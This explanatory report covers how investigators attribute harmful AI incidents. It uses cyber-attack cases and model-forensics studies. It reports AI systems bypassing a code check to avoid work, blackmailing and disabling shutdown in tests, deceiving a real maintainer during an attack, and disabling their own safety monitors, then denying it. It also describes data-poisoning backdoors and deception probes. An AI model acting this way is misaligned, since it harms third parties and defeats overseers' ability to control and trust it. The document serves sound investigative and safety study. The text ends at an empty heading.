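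Suppose the election agency in the polling-date case has found the Wednesday messages in its own logs, which rules out a person posing as the assistant.

| Finding | Mistake | Faulty setup | Tampering by an outsider | Tampering by an insider | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The district usually votes for the opposition | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The assistant denied the error to a reporter | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
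| The district has a school board vote on Wednesday | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The logs show that the lookup returned Tuesday, and the system prompt contains no date | Fits | Strongly against | Fits | Against | Fits |
| The logs show no outside text in the conversations | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Rewording the question brings the right date eight times in ten | Fits | Against | Against | Against | Weakly against |

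News reports would probably lead with the first two findings, but they don't help identify the cause. The school board vote is more persuasive, though it fits both a model error and sabotage. It explains how a model could confuse two dates, but a saboteur who wanted a believable wrong date would have picked that Wednesday too.

A mistake ranks first because no finding counts against it. Misalignment is a close second because the only finding against it is weak. A model that meant to mislead voters would probably do so however they asked, but it might not be consistent. The evidence against the insider explanation comes largely from the logs, which an insider could have altered, so the agency should ask the company that runs the model whether it has its own record of the same conversations. A backdoor that responds only to one exact wording would pass the rewording test, so the last row is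 weaker evidence against tampering than it looks.

The method has not performed well in experiments. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) gave fifty intelligence analysts a hypothesis-testing task and trained some of them in the method. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps, and the evidence that the method reduced their bias was mixed. It may even have made their judgements less consistent. A completed table therefore does not guarantee a sound conclusion, but it does show outsiders which finding the conclusion depends on, which makes it easier for them to object.

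### Sony Pictures, 2014

On 24 November 2014, staff at Sony Pictures found their computer screens showing a skeleton and a threat from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. The attackers wiped thousands of machines and leaked salaries, private emails and unreleased films. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. In mid-December the attackers threatened cinemas that planned to show it, and Sony temporarily cancelled the release.

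The FBI named the North Korean government on 19 December, less than four weeks after the attack became visible. It gave three reasons: the malware resembled code that North Korean hackers had used before, it contained internet addresses that known North Korean systems had contacted, and the tools resembled those in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The FBI said it could not share everything because of the need to protect its sources and methods. North Korea denied the accusation and proposed a joint investigation.

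Many security specialists, including Bruce Schneier, were not persuaded by the published evidence. Hackers copy each other's code and route attacks through other people's computers, so each published reason had another possible explanation. The intruders' first email to Sony's executives demanded money and did not mention the film. They also seemed to know the company's network well, which suggested an insider. One security firm, Norse, presented the FBI with a theory that a former employee was involved. Another, Taia Global, analyzed the attackers' English and argued that they were more likely to be Russian speakers.

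James Comey, then the FBI's director, answered in January 2015 that the attackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their connection, exposing internet addresses that only North Koreans used. This argument was much better than the December ones, but Comey did not publish the addresses. Later that month the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had been inside North Korean networks for years before the attack. If so, officials had good reason to be confident and to keep the basis for their confidence secret.

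The government added to its case slowly. According to Eichensehr, it imposed sanctions a few weeks after the FBI's statement, then brought criminal charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, in September 2018. The supporting affidavit, more than 170 pages long, linked email and social media accounts from the Sony attack to Park and to other North Korean operations. Outsiders could finally check much of the government's reasoning, nearly four years after the accusation.

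The sceptics seem to have been wrong about North Korea, but they were right that the evidence the FBI published in December 2014 did not justify its certainty. People who could not see the rest of the evidence had to decide how far to trust the FBI. Eichensehr argues that international law should require a government that publicly accuses another to give enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. But in the Sony case, such a rule might have forced the United States either to expose its access to North Korean networks or to stay silent about an attack it could explain. Eichensehr accepts that a state may stay silent, and would apply the rule only to states that choose to accuse.

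### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

Malware began shutting down the organisers' computers as the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics started in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. It hit the wireless network, the Games' website and the app that held spectators' tickets. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer. Unlike the Sony attackers, whoever sent it made no demands and claimed no credit.

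Security companies had copies of the malware within days, but its code pointed to too many suspects. Part of it resembled a program from Lazarus, the North Korean group that investigators blame for the Sony attack. The company Intezer found fragments that also appeared in code from Chinese groups. Others noticed similarities to NotPetya, destructive malware that several governments would soon attribute to the Russian military. Cisco's research group Talos warned that such overlaps were too weak to identify the attacker, and that someone might have planted them.

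The clue that pointed most firmly to North Korea was in the Rich header, a small hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in the programs they produce. It lists the tools and versions used to build the program, so it works a little like a fingerprint. The header in the file-wiping part of Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a Lazarus program. Few investigators would have thought to look there, which made the match seem like a trace the attacker had left by accident.

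Researchers at Kaspersky then compared the record with the program it belonged to. The record listed a Microsoft toolset from 1998, but the program referred to a Microsoft component newer than that toolset, and other features showed that someone had built the program with a 2010 version. The record could not be genuine, so somebody had copied it from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky published this finding in March 2018, about a month after the attack.

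A perfect match with Lazarus was equally likely to appear if Lazarus wrote the malware or if someone with a copy of a Lazarus program wanted people to think so. Investigators could tell the difference only because the header contradicted the code. Lazarus might in theory have forged its own fingerprint as a double bluff, but it is hard to see what it would gain by planting more evidence against itself where hardly anyone would look.

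After exposing the forgery, investigators still needed different evidence to identify the forger. Anonymous US officials had told the *Washington Post* in late February that Russian military intelligence was responsible, without showing why. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, started with the booby-trapped documents that the attackers had emailed to people connected with the Games. He traced them to a set of servers, and eventually to a web address that the FBI had linked to the hacking of US state election systems in 2016. The attackers had made the ordinary mistake of reusing infrastructure, which their careful work on the header did nothing to hide. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks.

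Intent would have been a poor guide to the attacker in the first days. Russia had a grievance because the Olympic authorities had barred its team for doping, so its athletes were competing under a neutral name. North Korea had a long history of attacks on the South, but at that same ceremony its athletes marched with South Korea's under one flag. A hasty public accusation could have damaged the talks between the two countries.

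### Anthropic names a Chinese group, 2025

In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic attributed a spying operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It had detected the operation in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts.

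The report explains in detail how the operation worked. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and their software passed the results from one task to the next. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

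The report states who was responsible but does not explain what connected the accounts to China or to the Chinese state. It also lists no internet addresses, domains or file signatures, which security companies normally publish so that others can search their own networks. Specialists including Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about this. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, went further and suggested that people who wanted regulation to favour their own companies were using dubious studies to frighten the public.

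The complaint about evidence is fair. The Congressional Research Service notes that security companies usually support their attributions with research on tradecraft, malware, infrastructure and intent, and that they have generally avoided blaming states, preferring to name a tracked group. Anthropic named both a group and a state. It was in an unusual position because it owned the tool, rather than being the victim or an outside investigator. It probably had account details, connection addresses and the operators' own instructions, and some of these may be good evidence. But Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only how the group used Claude. That is a narrow basis for claiming state sponsorship, which is a claim about who backed the operators. Lin treats the machine, the person using it and the party ultimately responsible as separate things to identify.

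Anthropic's public response dealt with a different error. The day after publication, it corrected its summary of the report to say that the AI had made thousands of requests, often several per second, rather than thousands per second. The closest it came to addressing the evidence was a statement already in the report that it had notified the authorities and industry partners and had shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. The people who most needed the technical details may therefore have had them. Everyone else was in the same position as the Sony sceptics, except that they were relying on a company's word. This does not make the attribution wrong, but the report contains very little that would let someone test it.

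The operation also shows how AI may weaken some of the old indicators. The group used mostly standard, freely available hacking tools, so there was little distinctive code to compare. An AI agent doesn't take lunch breaks that could hint at a time zone, or make mistakes in English that could hint at a native language such as Spanish. The person who approves its work still has a working day, but leaves far fewer traces than someone who types every command.

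### What carries over to AI incidents

Investigators of AI incidents have the same reason to be suspicious of convenient evidence. The investigators of Olympic Destroyer asked what a forger could have copied and what a forger would have overlooked. The same questions apply to a transcript in which an agent appears to confess, or a prompt that seems to come from a foreign operator, because a person can write either in a minute. It is much harder to falsify the model provider's logs, the victim's network records and a third company's server data so that they all support the same false account.

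Identifying a model narrows the search less than identifying a rare piece of malware, because thousands of customers may use the same model, with the same habits of work. A match identifies the tool, but investigators still have to find the customer who used it. Intent is also less useful as evidence. Investigators can study a government's interests and history before an attack, then ask whether the attack serves those interests. They have no such record for a model's intent. Asking who benefits from the polling error would point to the governing party even if the model had simply misread a date.

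In other respects AI investigators are better off. They can rerun a model if it is still available, whereas nobody could make the Sony attackers repeat the break-in with one detail changed. The election agency can send the model the same question a thousand times, then remove the school board vote from the model's material and send the question a thousand times more. If the error disappears, that is far better evidence of the cause than any trace in a log. The agency also has the model's written reasoning, which can be unreliable, but hackers leave no equivalent. However, a rerun only shows how a model tends to behave under the conditions that investigators managed to recreate, and a rare error may never come back. The developer may also have withdrawn the model or closed off access to it.

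The greatest difference is who holds the evidence. Anyone with a copy of Olympic Destroyer could examine it, so rival companies on several continents worked on it at once, and one of them found the forgery within weeks. With an AI incident, the developer holds the model's internals, the training records and often the full reasoning. The FBI was in a similar position in December 2014, when it kept most of its evidence private and the public had to take its word. Unlike the FBI, however, the developer is a suspect. It has an obvious interest in finding that a faulty setup or an outside attacker was to blame, and it may also gain from looking vigilant when the culprit is a foreign spy. Its findings still have value, and they deserve more belief when they go against its interest, as Anthropic's did when it replaced its mild explanation in September 2026. The election agency therefore has to deal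 with a conflict of interest, because the company best able to determine whether the model was at fault also supplied it.

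## How can investigators tell deception from a mistake?

Investigators can rerun a model after it takes a bad action. Researchers in a small field they call model forensics have begun to work out how to use this ability to find out why the model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes the work as neutral, since it may clear or incriminate a model.

The action alone doesn't show whether the model was deceptive or mistaken, so investigators test the model in situations where a deceptive model and a confused one would behave differently, and count how often it behaves each way.

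### From a transcript to an experiment

Investigators first preserve the evidence, because they can only rerun a situation that they can rebuild. They need the full message history and a copy of the files as they stood when the model acted. In the polling-date case, they would save the voter's question, the system prompt, the table of dates and the exact version of the model before anybody corrects the table. If an agent used live websites, its situation is harder to rebuild because the websites will have changed, and investigators may have to get another model to imitate them. A model's choices are also partly random, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun report as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. One rerun that goes well proves little, so investigators run the same situation many times and compare rates.

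Next, investigators read the chain of thought, mainly to get ideas about what to test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a perfect source of yes-or-no answers about a model would not replace this reading, because investigators would not know what to ask. For example, if the assistant's reasoning mentions the school board vote on Wednesday, that suggests it confused the dates. If so, the error should disappear when that vote is removed from the material. If the model was steering opposition voters away from the polls, the error should remain, and should depend on what the model can see about how the district votes.

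*Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes this a general standard, judging an explanation of a model's behaviour by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. It also describes an automated system that has produced thousands of such explanations from real user conversations. Such an explanation can be right even if nobody knows what happened inside the model or in its training.

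Changing one feature at a time can miss a real cause. *Why did my model do that?*, an earlier post on model forensics, describes a test in which Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The company's files contained a legal review, which revealed that its main client was using the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 per cent of runs, the model added concerns to the email. The rate fell to 35 per cent when the researchers removed the ethical content, and to about 3 per cent only when they removed several kinds of content together. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden had no effect until the other reasons for concern had been removed, so an investigator who tested the country alone would have wrongly ruled it out.

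A change can also be incomplete, for example if the agency deletes the school board vote from its table but leaves it on a web page that the assistant reads. Or the change can accidentally alter something else. Investigators therefore want several tests that could not all go wrong for the same reason.

Finally, investigators look for concealment. They give the model a chance to hide what it did and check whether it does so more often after a bad action than after a good one.

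### Kimi K2 Thinking and the unwanted work

The clearest worked example in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concerns another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Researchers asked it to set up an automatic check that would stop anyone saving changes to a software library while the code contained a certain kind of error, and then to save one small file. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the file. The model could either fix them all or bypass the check, which was against its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs.

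The model's chains of thought often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested that it was avoiding work, along with claims that its approach was more proper than the user's. But the model might also have misunderstood the task and concluded that it should leave the errors alone. The researchers tested a prediction from each explanation. If the model was avoiding work, it should get round the check less often as the number of errors fell, and the rate did fall smoothly. If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes give the same wrong answer when the researchers asked what somebody else ought to do in that position, but it never did.

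Asking a model to judge the same act by someone else can help show whether it knows the rule it broke. *Why did my model do that?* describes another experiment, in which Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. When the researchers continued the same run and asked whether this had been legitimate, the model said yes 80 per cent of the time, but it never said yes when they described the act as someone else's. An investigator who had asked only the first question would have concluded that the model did not know the rule.

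The researchers now had good evidence that Kimi got round the check to avoid work. To test whether it also registered that its developers would disapprove, they let it choose how broadly a reviewer would look at its changes. Only a broad review would find the workaround. If Kimi was trying to hide the workaround, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after getting round the check than after fixing the errors. They found no such difference. They concluded that the laziness was real, that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, and that they could easily be wrong.

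They had several reasons for this caution. The model might have recognised the choice as a test, failed to understand that a narrow review would protect it, or had some other motive that outweighed hiding. The number of runs also matters. In an investigation with 100 runs, a 13 per cent rate would produce about 13 workarounds. A model that hid one workaround in ten would have about a one in four chance of hiding none of them.

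Finding no cover-up is better evidence against deception than against misalignment, because misalignment requires only that the model noticed the conflict and went ahead. A model can do that openly, like an employee who skips a tedious safety check and doesn't lie about it. Kimi's claim that its own way was more proper than the user's suggests that it had noticed a difference between the two.

One remedy is to try the test on a model known to be hiding something. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an attempt to build a matched pair of models for this purpose. Both send money to an email address that differs by one letter from a friend's. One has secret instructions to do so. The other is doing its job honestly, but the researchers have edited its records so that it sees only the wrong address. A sound investigation should incriminate only the model with the secret instructions,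 even though the payments look identical. If a test can't tell the two models apart, its results on Kimi shouldn't reassure anyone.

### Alarming readings that weakened

Anthropic reported that leading models resorted to blackmail in some simulated workplaces, which many people took as a sign that models want to survive. Hopman and colleagues later examined a version in which a model faced deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed someone in 86 per cent of runs, but its prompt told it to analyse its situation and what this meant for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18 per cent. Macar and colleagues separately found that the sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed someone.

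These results weaken the claim that the models were trying to save themselves, but they do not excuse the blackmail. The instruction did not mention blackmail, and without the instruction the model still blackmailed someone in 18 per cent of runs. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in its original tests.

The experiment in which models disabled their own shutdown mechanism was resolved more fully. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the original study as one that lacked a control to separate self-preservation from simpler explanations. The models had two conflicting instructions, to finish their maths problems and to permit the shutdown. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear which instruction took priority, the behaviour disappeared. A model trying to protect itself would have had as much reason to resist after the clarification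 as before.

Other innocent explanations are weaker than they look. In one test, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to help an older model solve maths problems, and it often copied answers from the practice set into the prompt. When the software made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, the copying stopped. The researchers took this as a sign of poor judgement rather than cheating. But a model that had recognised it was cheating might also stop once it had to report on itself. Repeating the test with notes the model believed nobody would read could help distinguish these explanations.

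Showing that a model behaves better under different conditions does little to excuse its misbehaviour. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) tested seven open-weight models and found that the same models stayed within their limits under some conditions and crossed them under others. They crossed them more readily when the prompt supplied a reason or authorisation, or when the permitted route had permanently failed. The study takes its framework from criminology, where thieves are still held responsible even though people steal more from unlocked cars.

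### An alarming reading that survived

The Kimi study collected ten cases that turned out more innocent than they looked. AISI has since published one that turned out less innocent, from its own incident in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had written that the software maintainer it was trying to trick was a "persona" in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. If it did, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the model.

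When a run becomes too long for a model to handle, the model writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The AISI team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. The team then let the model continue, while another program imitated the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

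Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet when the team stopped and asked it about the situation, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Only a section headed DO NOT ATTACK greatly reduced the attacks, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Clarification ended the resistance to shutdown, but here the model's behavior didn't change with the facts about the victim and changed almost completely when the method was prohibited. Simple confusion about whether the maintainer existed can't easily explain that, and neither can open defiance, since the model usually obeyed an order it could not misread. It looks more like the model pursued its task regardless of harm unless someone expressly ruled the method out.

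The AISI team also studied the reasons Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument. In 90 per cent of its answers, the model cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted target, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a responsible exercise would never require an attack on one. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation.

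All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The team calls this motivated reasoning, and thinks training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems. Because the maintainer was real, any argument that led to a wrong answer had to point towards a simulation, and a bad argument for the right answer is easier to overlook. A fairer test would include simulated targets. The comparison between models avoids this problem because they all faced the same facts. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability is a poor explanation.

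Mythos 5 does not fit neatly into either category. It invented people to influence the maintainer, and this was deception whatever the model took the maintainer to be, because the scheme worked only if the maintainer believed those people existed. Whether it was also misalignment depends on what the model recognised while it was acting. Its correct answers show that it could recognise the conflict when asked, but not that it did so during the attack. The models mentioned harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model.

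Other models behaved this way too. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would hurt a real person. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found a clear gap in three models. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 1 per cent or less for four of the others.

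The low figures may make the newer models look better behaved than they are. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its alignment in only 2 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's later releases did so far more often. The later models may behave better or may just be better at recognising a test, and the AISI team could not tell which. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may look worse than it is. In 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked only because it had correctly recognised that nothing was real.

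AISI has an interest in the result, since blaming the model makes AISI's own weak supervision look less important. It has tried to offset this by working alongside Anthropic, which published a separate analysis, and by giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. AISI could not examine how Anthropic had trained the model, so the training explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Why the written reasoning is not a confession

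All of these investigations used chains of thought, but several showed why investigators can't assume that a chain of thought is accurate. Kimi K2.5's chains of thought contained many reasons for warning the investors. The ethical content of the legal review had the largest effect on the model's behaviour, but it was not the reason cited most often. If investigators had ranked the causes by how often they were cited, they would have got the order wrong.

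A model's written reasons can also affect what it does. In one case in *Why did my model do that?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 deceived people about a sabotaged test, apparently to stay consistent with what it seemed to have done earlier. When the researchers removed the sentences about being the same model from its written reasoning, the rate of deception fell from 46.9 to 33 per cent, so those sentences contributed, but most of the deception did not depend on them.

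Motivated reasoning is a more serious problem because it can hide a harmful action from people and programs that read the reasoning for signs of bad intent. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding about one of its own incidents, that a program checking the transcripts would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model had already explained, wrongly, why its actions were acceptable. An investigator who reads such a transcript will find a sincere-looking error that happens to allow the attack, and no sign of bad intent. Investigators should therefore check the model's stated belief against the evidence it had. If the model kept the belief after the evidence weighed against it, the belief may be a result of what the model was doing rather than the cause.

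Investigators would still lose a lot if models stopped writing their reasoning in readable form. They could keep running experiments, but would have fewer ideas about which ones to run.

### What a result entitles someone to claim

Gupta and colleagues complain that researchers often demonstrate a striking behaviour and then describe it in terms of intent. To prevent this, they distinguish three levels of evidence by the claims each supports.

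| Level of evidence | What it supports | What it would mean in the polling-date case |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A model does a certain thing at a certain rate under stated conditions | The assistant replies "Wednesday" in 20 per cent of reruns |
| Functional | The behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in realistic use | Voters who get the reply come to believe it and plan to vote on the wrong day, however they worded the question |
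| Causal-mechanistic | A particular factor produces the behaviour, and rival explanations have failed | Removing the school board vote ends the error, while other changes of the same size do not |

An investigator does not have to establish these in order. The election agency might find the cause of the error before it knows whether any voter believed the message. The causal factor can also be outside the model, in a prompt or the surrounding software, so causal evidence does not always require access to the model's internals. But Gupta and colleagues treat any claim about intent as unsupported without it.

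By this standard, the Kimi study provides causal evidence that the amount of work affected the model's behaviour, but none that the model registered disapproval. AISI has causal evidence that a prohibition restrained Mythos 5 far more than facts did, but only indirect evidence about why training would produce a model that behaves this way.

Investigators cannot yet easily tell deception from a mistake by looking inside the model. Some researchers have built probes, small programs designed to detect deception from a model's internal state. Gupta and colleagues tested two of them on honest material, such as obvious sarcasm and translations of a line that someone else had written to deceive, and the probes often flagged it as deceptive. They seem to react to deceptive-sounding content as much as to any attempt to mislead.

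Even behavioural evidence depends on how it is scored. Gupta and colleagues had AI judges score the same model outputs for misalignment under different rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also checked a collection of deception tests whose creators reported 97.1 per cent agreement with human judges, and found that 18 per cent of the scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was false.

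Critics reply that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, and that the tobacco industry demanded such evidence to delay regulation. Gupta and colleagues accept that people may have to act on behavioural evidence alone, but object to describing uncertain evidence as settled. The distinction is reasonable, although a company under pressure could easily use the demand for causal proof as an excuse to do nothing.

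### When in doubt, call it an error

Some investigators can't run experiments. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations in which AI systems seemed to be scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They used a language model to score each post from 0 to 9 and told it to treat any doubtful case as an ordinary error. A post counted only if it scored at least 5, meaning that a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than an innocent one. From 183,420 posts that passed a first filter, they identified 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

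The strict default suits this material because a screenshot may be fake and rarely includes the instructions the model was following. People also like to post alarming things, so without a strict rule the count would mostly measure how excited people were about AI. Even with the rule, 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so raising the bar by one point would have removed almost three quarters of them. The strict rule also makes the trend harder to dismiss. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while the posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold.

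Yet the rule works worst against the models that people have most reason to fear. Suppose two models each delete a file to hide a failed test, and a clumsy one writes that the user must not see the file, while a careful one writes that it looked like a duplicate. Under the rule, investigators would record the clumsy model's deletion as an incident and the careful model's as an error. As models became better at supplying innocent reasons, the number of recorded incidents could fall while the number of real ones rose.

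A model can give innocent-sounding reasons for a harmful action without planning to deceive anyone. Mythos 5 gave such reasons for an attack on a real person, and nothing in the AISI investigation shows that it did so to fool a reader. If training rewards reasoning that makes a useful action look acceptable, investigators will find excuses in the model's reasoning.

The default is sensible for deciding what to count, but not for closing a case. An investigator who can't decide should record the cause as unresolved and keep the evidence, because several ambiguous cases may be informative together. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests checking whether a doubtful behaviour becomes more common as oversight weakens or as the model has more to gain. Honest mistakes should become more common on harder tasks, but there is no obvious reason for them to depend on whether anyone will check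 the work. Investigators have to vary the oversight without revealing that the model is being tested, because in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, telling models that they were being evaluated tended to lower the rate at which they crossed their limits.

### Monitoring switched off in October 2026

Two cases that OpenAI published on 20 October show how hard it can be to tell deception from a mistake, even for a developer with full access. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), both involved agents doing routine programming work inside the company. One agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. The other was copying in code from a different project when it removed the monitor that was watching it, and it then denied this to the programmer.

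Each action has a plausible innocent explanation. The agent that switched off the alerts had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it may have treated the alerts as messages. An agent copying code can leave something out or remove it because it doesn't seem to belong. The denial is more worrying, but as with the polling assistant, the model may have guessed confidently without checking its own changes. OpenAI had not yet determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring.

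Under the scoring rule in *Scheming in the wild*, an investigator in doubt would have attributed both cases to error. That would have been premature, because OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Eager but careless agents should remove monitors about as often as other components that get in the way equally. If they remove monitors more often, carelessness is a less plausible explanation. OpenAI could also repeat the chat-app case with the alerts sent somewhere else. An agent that was only trying to avoid sending messages would then have no reason to touch the alerts.

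To test the denial, investigators need a different experiment, in which the agent can see the record of its changes when the programmer asks about them. If the agent then admits the changes, it probably denied them at first because it hadn't checked. If it still denies them, OpenAI would have much stronger grounds for suspecting deception, but would still need to find out whether the agent had read the record correctly.

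## How can investigators tell whether a model or its records were tampered with?

Every experiment described so far relies on an unaltered model and accurate records. If someone has sabotaged the model, a rerun will reproduce the effects of the sabotage just as it would those of a mistake, and the investigator may take the result for the model's own tendency. If the records are false, the rerun starts from a situation that never existed.

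### Where tampering leaves traces

A person who wants to make an AI system misbehave can interfere with it in several places.

| Place | Trace it may leave | How to check | Who can usually check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples that link some cue to the bad behaviour | Trace the behaviour back to the examples behind it | The developer |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the model) | A file that differs from the released version | Compare it with a known good copy | The developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight |
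| System prompt | An edit with a time and an account name, but no approval | Compare the prompt in force with the last approved one | Whoever runs the assistant |
| Retrieved documents | A new or altered entry that appears just before the trouble starts | Replay the conversation with and without it | Whoever runs the assistant |
| Software supply chain | A component from an unexpected source or of the wrong version | Compare what is installed with the supplier's list | Whoever runs the assistant, with the supplier's help |

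Routine work leaves most of these traces too, because companies often change prompts, documents and software. Investigators therefore need to know who approved a change as well as what it was.

To check whether a model's weights were changed, investigators compute a hash of the file, a short string that changes if even one number in the file does. If it matches the hash the developer recorded, the file is the same as it was then. A file can still match if the model was trained on poisoned data, because the poisoning happened before the developer recorded the hash. Schneider and Breitinger pointed out in 2020 that an attacker could also restore a system to its original state after using it, so investigators need to hash the copy that was running when the model misbehaved.

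If the weights match, the model may have learned the behaviour in training. Developers can estimate which training examples contributed most to an output. For large models these estimates are approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat them as indicators rather than proof.

Reading the suspicious examples one at a time isn't enough either. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor by itself but plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples appear to help the model learn that the trigger, rather than something else about the task, calls for the bad behaviour. An investigator who tested only the suspicious examples could therefore wrongly clear the whole dataset. Comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained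 without the suspicious examples is safer, but may cost too much for a large model.

The election agency in the polling-date case can't do any of this because it only rents the model, but it can replay its logs, changing one component at a time. A useful replay would change only the name of the district, keeping everything else, including the school board vote on Wednesday. If the error disappears, the model may have learned something about that district, and the agency should ask the developer to look for a backdoor. If the error stays, the model is probably confusing the two dates.

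### Which evidence vanishes first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The data on the chips that run the model disappears first, sometimes before the model has finished its answer. The full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, is lost when the request ends unless the surrounding software saves it. Traffic between an agent and its tools survives only if someone was already recording it. Logs, if they were enabled, last longer. Document stores also last, but staff keep updating them, so a copy made a week later may be missing the relevant entry. The weights and the training data last longest.

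Investigators should first collect the evidence within their reach that will disappear soonest, even if longer-lasting evidence would prove more. The longer-lasting evidence is often the best evidence of poisoning, but usually the developer has it, and the organisation that first notices the harm has only what it thought to save.

Even a careful organisation can't prove which model it was using. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record of the exact model, settings and documents used to produce an answer. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but does not define such a record. Without one, an outside investigator has to assume that the model available today is the one that caused the harm.

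### One incident, three levels of confidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of the financial firm shows how much access matters. The firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and also makes an unauthorised transaction, and three parties investigate.

The model's provider has white-box access, meaning it can inspect the weights and the training data. The provider traces the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, the smaller set used to adapt an existing model to a task, and reports this with high confidence.

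The advisory firm has grey-box access, meaning it can see its own logs, prompts, documents and tool records but nothing inside the model. It finds a suspicious document, but replaying it does not reproduce the behaviour. Its transaction controls also ran as configured. The firm can therefore describe what happened in its own systems with medium confidence.

The regulator has black-box access, so it can see only the model's inputs and outputs. It can show that the harm was systematic by studying a substitute model built to imitate the original. Its confidence is low because it can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or in something the model read, and it learns too late that the provider has since updated the model.

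Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose these ratings to illustrate their argument, so the case does not measure how much more accurate insiders are. It also assumes an honest provider. Here the provider's own data was at fault, and a less candid company might have blamed the firm's document store. The firm, unlike the regulator, could have contradicted that claim, because its replay had already shown that the document was not enough to cause the steering. The firm's finding is worth more than "medium" suggests because it comes from a party with different interests and supports the provider's account with separate evidence.

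### What about 250 poisoned documents can do

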